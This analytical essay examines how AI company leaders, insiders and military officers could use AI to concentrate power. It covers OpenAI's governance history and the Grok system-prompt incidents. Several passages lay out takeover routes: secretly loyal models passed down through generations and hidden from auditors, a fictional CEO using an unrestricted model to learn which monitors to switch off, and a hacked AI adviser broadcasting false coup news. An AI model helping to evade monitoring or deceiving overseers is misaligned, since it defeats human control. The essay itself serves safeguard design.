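Control over who may use the most capable models has no close equivalent in ordinary companies. According to Forethought, many employees of AI companies can use new models months before the public, including "helpful-only" versions with few safety limits. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict this access. But a chief executive could ask for unrestricted and unmonitored use, arguing that it makes him more productive or reduces the company's legal risk, and his staff would find it hard to refuse. He can also influence how much computing power goes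 to his own projects.

Each of these steps has an ordinary business reason, just as each small step by an elected incumbent is lawful. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out harmful instructions that no law forbids, even if nobody planned this.

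### OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. According to OpenAI (2023), most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no shares, so they had no financial reason to keep a successful chief executive.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that Sam Altman would leave as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The statement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) repeated a report of three more departures, including that of the director of research.

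Neither interim chief executive gave the board much support. Murati pushed to bring Altman and Brockman back. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, replaced her after two days and threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, hired Altman and Brockman, but they returned to OpenAI a couple of days later, WRAL TechWire reported.

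Shear's term ended on 21 November, and on 29 November OpenAI formally announced Altman's return. OpenAI named a new board of three. Only one of them, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, had served on the board that dismissed Altman. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, according to Fortune (2023).

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, so his removal was not a coup in the sense used here, despite SiliconANGLE's headline. It looks more like the pattern Smith found in presidential systems, where legislatures often remove a president but cannot keep their preferred replacement in power for long. The board still needed senior staff to stay and an interim chief executive to back its decision, and an investor was ready to hire Altman. These events don't show whether the directors were right about him.

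Advanced AI could shift the balance in such a dispute toward whichever side the systems obey. If they followed the board, directors could dismiss a chief executive without worrying that researchers would leave with him. If they followed the chief executive, he could keep the company running after the board dismissed him, or make the dismissal impossible to carry out.

### The restructuring, 2024 to 2025

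Less than a year after the crisis, OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. The first version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

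Under the structure adopted on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of it, Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. According to a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up these shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its material assets. The Class N shares protect a check on the chief executive, whereas the share class in the founder example removed one.

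The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

These rules look stronger than the ones that failed in 2023, but the people on the two boards are mostly the same. The Foundation has eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board at the start. One of the seven has to leave the company's board within a year of the restructuring, but the other six will still supervise decisions they helped to make. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but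 its failure supports Weissman's larger point.

The restructuring fits the prediction about incumbents only in part. A lawful reorganisation with a respectable purpose would have removed the body that had dismissed the chief executive. But a company that needed huge sums of capital would have had reasons to reorganise under any leader, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Altman took no shares in the new company. The outcome also points to a difference between companies and states. A government can enforce a company's rules against its chief executive, whereas a president who weakens his own courts rarely faces any higher authority.

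### Sudden routes to control of the state

A system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users while working for someone they do not know about. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to introduce one. At present it would be hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without being noticed, because the training takes a lot of technical work by people who might object, and the deception researchers have produced so far is basic and easy to find.

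Automated AI research would remove the first obstacle. A chief executive could instruct the systems that do the company's research to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Years later, a government might buy systems from the company, or use them to design weapons, and test them carefully without detecting the loyalty. The chief executive could then order them to act all at once.

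How risky this is for the plotter depends on the auditors. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of finding the loyalty in each generation, and it has to survive five generations before the army adopts the technology. Its chance of surviving is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

so the plot will probably fail. Forethought fears that auditors will fall behind, because they may have weaker AI than the company and limited access to its models and training data. If only the first audit has any real chance of success, the loyalty survives with probability 0.8.

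The other route is to build a private army, which does not require the state to adopt anything. Raising one has always taken many people and a long time, so governments could notice and stop it. Forethought argues that a company far ahead in AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could then build the weapons. In its example, a company replaces its own employees, earns trillions of dollars and fills the country with factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build drones and takes power.

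For most of that story the company grows lawfully and in public, and only the final conversion to weapons is sudden. The chief executive acts when the state is about to take away his lawful options, much as Castillo did in Peru on the day he expected Congress to remove him. But the company in the story is far richer and more automated than any that exists.

### A quiet takeover

The most detailed account of how an AI company's chief executive could take power is a fictional scenario, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025). In it, AI systems do most of the research at a company called OpenBrain by July 2027. The chief executive fears that the government will soon regulate or nationalise the company. He has private access to a model that refuses no requests and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether it could make the company's future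 AI systems loyal to him.

The model needs access to some databases and computers, and needs certain monitoring systems switched off. The chief executive arranges this in August. He already has many of the permissions, and he gets the rest from a few compliant employees by telling them he is investigating spies. The next generation of systems appears to follow the company's published rules but serves him.

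The government then sets up an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but too late to matter. In 2028 OpenBrain's AI lobbies for a single national project, and the president uses emergency economic powers to give OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power. The rivals' leaders demand an audit, which finds nothing because the AI can deceive weaker systems. The AI's products spread through the economy and the armed forces, while it writes the chief executive's speeches and favours him on social media. A politician close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. He could probably stage a military coup, but he doesn't need to, because he replaces the president's other advisers with his own people and rules through the president.

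Forethought's head of state moves gradually under lawful powers and finishes with a sudden, open break. Kastner's chief executive starts with one secret, abrupt move within his company, then spends years gaining influence by means that look lawful. This fits his position, because he has an incumbent's power over the company's computers and no power over the state. If he took this path, opponents who waited for an open attempt on the state would miss their only easy chance to stop him.

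The story depends on four assumptions: developers know how to give AI the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what goals it has, one company is well ahead, and that company's leader wants power. Kastner admits that the first two are in tension, since it is hard to instil goals that nobody can verify. An AI loyal to the chief executive would look the same from the outside as one using the chief executive for its own ends, which might deter a cautious plotter.

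The AI Futures Project's members put the probability that a chief executive becomes dictator through AI at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI itself does not take over. These are guesses, and the range is wide because there is little evidence. The political half of the story is easier to doubt. Social media algorithms and good speeches may shift some votes without giving one man control of a government, and his rivals would also have AI advisers, although in the story those advisers secretly work for him.

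### Lawful ways to gain influence

A chief executive can gain influence over a government without a secret loyalty. Unlike soldiers or rebels, a company can lawfully sell the state something it depends on, and the resulting influence can grow for years.

Revenue is the most basic source of power for leaders of AI companies. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, notes that no company today earns even 1 percent of the world's income. If AI replaced most workers, AI companies might pay most of a country's taxes. If one company paid 30 percent of them, a dispute that stopped its business would threaten that revenue, so ministers would be cautious about starting one.

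Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on oil revenue have less reason to listen to their citizens. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she estimates that oil provides about 30 percent of public revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found oil, or because 30 percent is too small a share to have this effect. Existing democracies are safe from the effect if the first explanation is right, but not necessarily if the second is.

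Companies already lobby, and AI could make their lobbying far more intensive. Hadshar imagines a separate campaign for each member of Congress, offering them money and superhuman help with re-election. Nobody knows how well this would work. An AI system would also find it hard to recognise these campaigns as an abuse, since a single request for help with lobbying is normal.

A company gains influence when others depend on it as their one supplier, even if it never asks for any. Developing the best models costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little, so the market may favour a few firms or just one. Hadshar points out that if one company is far ahead, only its own systems are capable enough to test its products, and a government cannot trust that test. In her article's fictional example, a company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a government council and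 supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block one of its mergers, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails.

A company's leader can also enter government as an adviser. Kastner compares his character's post to Peter Thiel's role in the first Trump administration and Elon Musk's at the start of the second. Such advisers hold no executive office and can lose their influence as soon as the president tires of them or falls from power. The Guptas lost theirs when Zuma fell. Advisers gain more lasting influence by choosing who fills other posts, which is also how the Guptas became influential.

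### Concentration without a seizure

Nobody in these cases has to intend to take power. Hadshar thinks power could concentrate through wealth and through people losing the ability to understand what is happening, as well as through deliberate seizures. In her example from the interview, the United States still holds elections, but party insiders choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Almost nobody has a job, so candidates compete on state handouts. A few wealthy people decide foreign policy and investment, and most voters accept this because they are getting richer.

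Her interviewer, Qureshi, doubted that citizens who had fought for the vote would let it go. Hadshar agreed that countries like the United States would probably not abolish the vote, but thought it could stop influencing the decisions that matter. She also expected governments to redistribute some of the new wealth, but worried that people living on handouts could no longer strike or withhold taxes, so they would have little to bargain with if the government turned against them.

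Hadshar and her co-author Davidson both take all three causes seriously, but Hadshar gives deliberate seizures less weight relative to the other two than Davidson does. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* treats the difference between deliberate and unplanned concentration as more important than the difference between sudden and gradual concentration.

That view limits what the claim about incumbents and outsiders can explain. Under the fourth premise, people choose the route most likely to succeed. If a company gains power because its products are good and its customers have no alternative, nobody has chosen a route. The process would probably be gradual, but markets and technology would set the pace, not the chief executive's position. Position matters again once someone notices the accumulated power and decides to use or protect it.

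### Could a company gather force unnoticed?

A company probably couldn't build an army without the government noticing, because factories need land, electricity, chips and raw materials, and the security services exist partly to find rival armed forces. Taking over an existing state is also much easier than replacing it, because soldiers and officials already obey it. When the United States occupied Japan after 1945, it governed through the emperor and the existing bureaucracy. On this view, a company's leader would do better to win over the president, or to become indispensable inside a nationalised AI project.

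Forethought answers that discovery has so far depended on people. A private army needed thousands of recruits, any of whom could talk, but if machines do the designing and building, there are no such witnesses. That answers the point about informers but not the one about land and electricity. Forethought's better reply to the second point is that a factory for ordinary robots looks the same whether or not its owner means to use it for weapons, so the government could see everything and still not know the owner's intent.

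For the near future, the sceptics have the stronger case. General-purpose robots cannot yet run an arms industry on their own, while governments already buy AI and take advice from the people who sell it. Winning over the government also suits company leaders, who can take lawful steps towards power but have no army. Kastner's chief executive ends up winning over the government even though he has hidden access to the armed forces. The sudden route would become more realistic if one company gained a very large lead and controlled physical production.

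### What the state can do to a company

States have many ways to resist the leaders of AI companies. The public terms of OpenAI's restructuring show one of them in detail. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the plan, and agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI make the commitments she wanted.

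California secured continuing duties from OpenAI, which must give the state's attorney general 21 days' written notice before its nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N shares. Twenty-one days is not long to examine a complicated transaction, but the requirement prevents the company from completing one before the state hears of it. The attorney general may also hire experts for the review at the nonprofit's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the San Francisco courts settle disputes.

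National governments have stronger means, including contracts, regulation and emergency economic powers. A recent dispute between Anthropic, another leading AI developer, and the US Department of War, as the administration now calls the defense department, shows that conflicts over military use of AI have already begun. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call it "a warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power. A department can drop a supplier that refuses its terms only if it has other capable suppliers. Likewise, a company that relies on government orders can hardly refuse a demand it thinks dangerous. Whose power people should worry about therefore depends on which side has alternatives.

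The incumbent president controls the federal means of pressuring AI companies. Since *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the FTC's commissioners, and so could in principle use the agency to punish a company that would not cooperate. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight may make it harder for companies to seize power but easier for officials. This concern applies less to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, because they do not answer to the president.

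### Safeguards for each route

Forethought, Kastner and Hadshar propose many safeguards, and each works against some routes better than others.

| Route | Main safeguard | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored use of models by the chief executive | Logs and approval by several people, with no exception for executives | Slows the company down |
| Secret loyalty | Outside audits of the model, its training data and the code | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company |
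| Hidden build-up of force | Government inspection of what factories could make | Ordinary factories and arms factories may look alike |
| Dependence on one supplier | Several independent suppliers | One company may be far ahead |
| Lobbying, revenue and advisers | Public information on capabilities, and wide access to AI for strategy and analysis | Most of the conduct is legal |

Security against the company's own leaders is the most unusual of these, because companies normally design security to keep outsiders away. Forethought suggests having different teams control different stages of development and several people review all the code. A company could also take a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and keep copies in several places, so that any later change would show. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty introduced during training, so the other measures are still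 needed.

Kastner adds that no single person or AI should understand the whole security system. In his story, the chief executive succeeds because he uses a model with knowledge of the entire development process to find out exactly which monitors to switch off. Kastner also thinks that powerful models used inside a company should follow the same published rules as the models it sells. Under those rules, the chief executive would not have had a model that never refused him. Kastner expects these measures to be considerably easier than preventing AI itself from seizing power, if the government takes the problem seriously early enough.

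Using several suppliers protects a government only if they are independent. If three arms manufacturers all design their systems with the same company's AI, a secret loyalty in that AI could affect all three. Forethought therefore wants different AI developers behind the different manufacturers. Hadshar also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no single government or company decides who can run the most capable systems.

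## Military officers and AI company employees with access but no authority

Until AI systems can do a company's research on their own, a chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model needs engineers to build it. Those engineers could also try to take power for themselves, and so could the officers who operate a military's AI systems. Neither group leads the state or the company, but both have access to systems that many other people depend on.

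### Access and authority

Authority is a recognised right to make decisions that others have to follow, while access is the practical ability to use or change something. A bank manager has the authority to approve a loan. The technician who maintains the bank's computers lacks that authority but may be able to alter the loan's record. Chief executives have authority and can usually demand access, but an engineer who can edit a chatbot's instructions has access without the right to decide what it tells the public.

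The difference affects pace because authority can build up lawfully and access is easy to lose. A president's appointees stay in their posts, and removing the president takes an election or an impeachment. A company can cancel an engineer's login in an afternoon. The engineer can't defend a small misuse as a legitimate step, and he would probably lose his access if it were discovered. If the revised claim is right, he will therefore prepare in secret and then use all his access at once. He may also be able to prepare alone, unlike a colonel, whose recruits might report him.

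Officers are a mixed case because they do have authority over troops. A general can lawfully order a brigade to move, and his security clearance may let him use powerful cyber tools. But he has no right to decide who governs or to change the advice other units receive.

### A coup through a shared adviser

In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army still consists mainly of human soldiers but relies on AI for strategic advice. Several companies supply AI advisers, but most personnel use the best one. As tension with a foreign adversary rises, some high-ranking officers become convinced that the civilian government will do irreparable harm to national security. Among them are the few people with clearance to use the most advanced cyber tools. They break into the adviser and have it tell all military personnel at once that a coup has already taken place with broad support in the armed forces.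 They quickly seize key government buildings and set up an interim government, and nobody in the military seriously opposes them.

The preparation ends with the break-in. Much of what made it possible was not part of any plot, since the army chose the best adviser and the officers presumably got their clearances the usual way. The strike begins when the false advice goes out and ends when the plotters hold the buildings.

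The false advice makes officers expect the plotters to win, as a radio announcement does in Singh's account of coups. It may work better than radio. An officer who doubts a broadcast can phone a colleague, but a colleague who has consulted the same adviser will have received the same answer, and the two could mistake one lie for two independent reports.

The plan has weak points. Davidson says on AXRP that a coup announcement has to be credible, so the false advice would need to match events, such as troops at the ministries. The plotters would therefore still need soldiers who obey them. Personnel who use a different adviser would get a different answer, and the head of government could address the country by phone, as Erdoğan did in 2016. Even a coup that wins over the army can fail later. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one after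 discontent spread through society.

Plotters could also control the AI adviser through a secret loyalty, which someone would have to plant during its development. The supplier's employees are best placed to do this but command no soldiers, and military officers usually have no way to alter the model. Each group would probably have to recruit from the other, which brings back the risk that a recruit will reveal the plot.

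### Two changes to Grok

Two incidents at Elon Musk's company xAI show what one employee with access can do, though neither was an attempt to take power. Both involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI's chatbot, Grok, receives before each user's question.

On 23 February 2025, users reported that Grok's prompt, which xAI let them read, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed this the same day (The Decoder, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). He said that the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, that Musk was not involved and that "the system is working as it should".

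The change in May had more visible effects. On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to the supposed genocide, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late the next day, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process.

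xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have a team on watch around the clock. It did not name the person responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved. It did not name the employee in February either, so in both cases the claim that someone acted without authority rests on the company's word.

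A commentator quoted by Cheddar thought it "awfully easy" for the people in charge of such systems to manipulate the version of the truth those systems give. If xAI's account is right, a person doesn't have to be in charge to do this. One edit affected Grok's answers to users across the social network X.

Both Grok changes were short-lived because outsiders could see them. In February users could read the instruction itself, and in May they could see its effect in the answers. A loyalty trained into a model would leave no instruction to read and might have no effect until its author wanted one. The quick discovery of the Grok changes is therefore weak evidence of how quickly anyone would find a hidden loyalty.

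### Small groups inside AI companies

GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to keep some future systems to themselves. Access might extend to the whole company, to selected teams or to a few individuals such as senior managers. A smaller group has fewer people who could misuse a system, but also fewer who could notice and report misuse.

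Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who could freely set the system prompt might tell the model to always act in his interest, and they cite the February incident as a related example. They leave rogue employees outside the scope of their paper but mention that one might tamper with training so that later generations of models stay loyal to him.

The main scenario concerns an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the company's next model. The group might set out to gain power, or drift into it as they find more uses for the model. Corporate misconduct normally needs intermediaries and leaves documents behind, but an AI system could do much of the work without either. If the company's progress came from better software, there would also be no new data centres or unusual chip purchases to warn outsiders.

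The scenario is hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the public knows very little about how companies control internal access. They also think the resulting threat to democratic institutions could be gradual or abrupt, so their paper doesn't support a prediction about pace.

The researchers in this scenario have access without authority, and the executive depends on their silence. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, only senior leaders might keep access to the best models. An engineer acting alone would then be less of a danger, but nobody would be left to report the executive.

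### Slow preparation and sudden effect

The definition of an abrupt strategy used so far counts only open moves, not planning. That works for the Thai coup of 2006, because officers who are discussing a plot have not yet gained any power. It works less well for officers who secretly control the army's AI adviser, because they have already gained power. If they spent two years gaining that control and three hours using it, their takeover would count as abrupt only because the definition leaves out the two years.

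The definition also makes the prediction too easy to confirm, because anyone who hides every move except the last counts as abrupt, whatever their position. Researchers could avoid this by timing the hidden changes to systems and the open moves separately. If the claim is right, a person with access but no authority will have a long hidden phase and a short open one, while an incumbent with a friendly legislature will have a long open phase.

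Some people with access might never strike. An engineer could make a government's AI adviser slant its answers slightly towards one party for years. This influence would be gradual and hidden, much like the Guptas' influence over appointments in South Africa. That fits the revised claim that people tend to take steps one at a time when those steps go unobserved. Secrecy is therefore a safer prediction for this group than a sudden strike. They need to strike only if they want something that hidden influence can't give them, such as the top office.

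It would be hard to test any of this by counting cases. Researchers can study only the hidden changes that someone discovered or used.

### Detection before the strike and response after it

Long preparation gives defenders more chances to discover a plot. Suppose that preparing one takes 24 months, that auditors have a 5 percent chance of finding it each month, and that the authorities would defeat half of all strikes. The plot succeeds with probability

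0.95²⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 0.15.

If the auditors' monthly chance rises to 10 percent, this falls to

0.90²⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 0.04.

To achieve the same reduction without better audits, the authorities would have to defeat about 86 percent of strikes instead of 50 percent. With only one month of preparation, better audits would barely help, reducing the plot's chance of success from about 48 to 45 percent. Detecting a plot before the strike therefore matters more when preparation is long. The Grok changes took effect as soon as someone made them, so only an effective review or a quick response could have limited them.

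The calculation assumes that every month brings a new chance of discovery. But a dormant loyalty gives auditors no new clues, so repeating the same test may never reveal it. The chance of discovery grows over time only if the tests improve or different teams use different methods.

The response still matters, partly because plotters who expect to lose may not try. Davidson warns that designing military AI systems to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, so that they take no side, could help a plotter. He thinks someone who secretly controlled 10 percent of the systems could succeed if the other 90 percent stayed inactive.

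### Safeguards against insiders

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies grant access to their most advanced models in tiers, according to what each person needs and possibly to security clearance. One internal team would oversee how the company uses such models, and a separate board would supervise decisions about them. The recommendations draw partly on other industries. In the United States, for example, a company may need a permit that sets the conditions for testing a new pesticide.

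The logs and joint approvals that would restrain a chief executive would also restrain his employees. Forethought suggests comparing the logs with each person's duties, because requests over many sessions may form a suspicious pattern even if each one looks innocent. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more approvals. A company could also ask testers to try to plant a hidden loyalty in its AI under realistic conditions, and see whether its audits find it. Forethought thinks many people would try to seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity. If so, these measures could stop many attempts without anyone having to identify the plotters.

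Officers with advanced cyber tools need similar supervision, even when they use them for defence, because finding a weakness to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Several people should monitor this work. Commanders would have to make sure that different units used different AI advisers. Buying advisers from several companies would not be enough, since the army in Forethought's scenario had done so and most personnel still chose the same adviser.

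Forethought also wants whistleblowers to be protected and AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Such alerts would not depend on a colleague noticing the request, which matters most when very few employees have access.

Tiered access keeps powerful models away from most employees, whereas Forethought wants many teams, auditors and government bodies to have the best AI research capabilities, so that no small group gets far ahead. A company could reconcile the two approaches by separating permission to inspect a system from permission to change it. Many people could then look for tampering, and nobody could alter the system alone. xAI's promises after May 2025 roughly followed this division, since anyone could read Grok's prompts and no employee could change them without review. The review requirement is harder to enforce, as someone had already got around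 xAI's existing review process.
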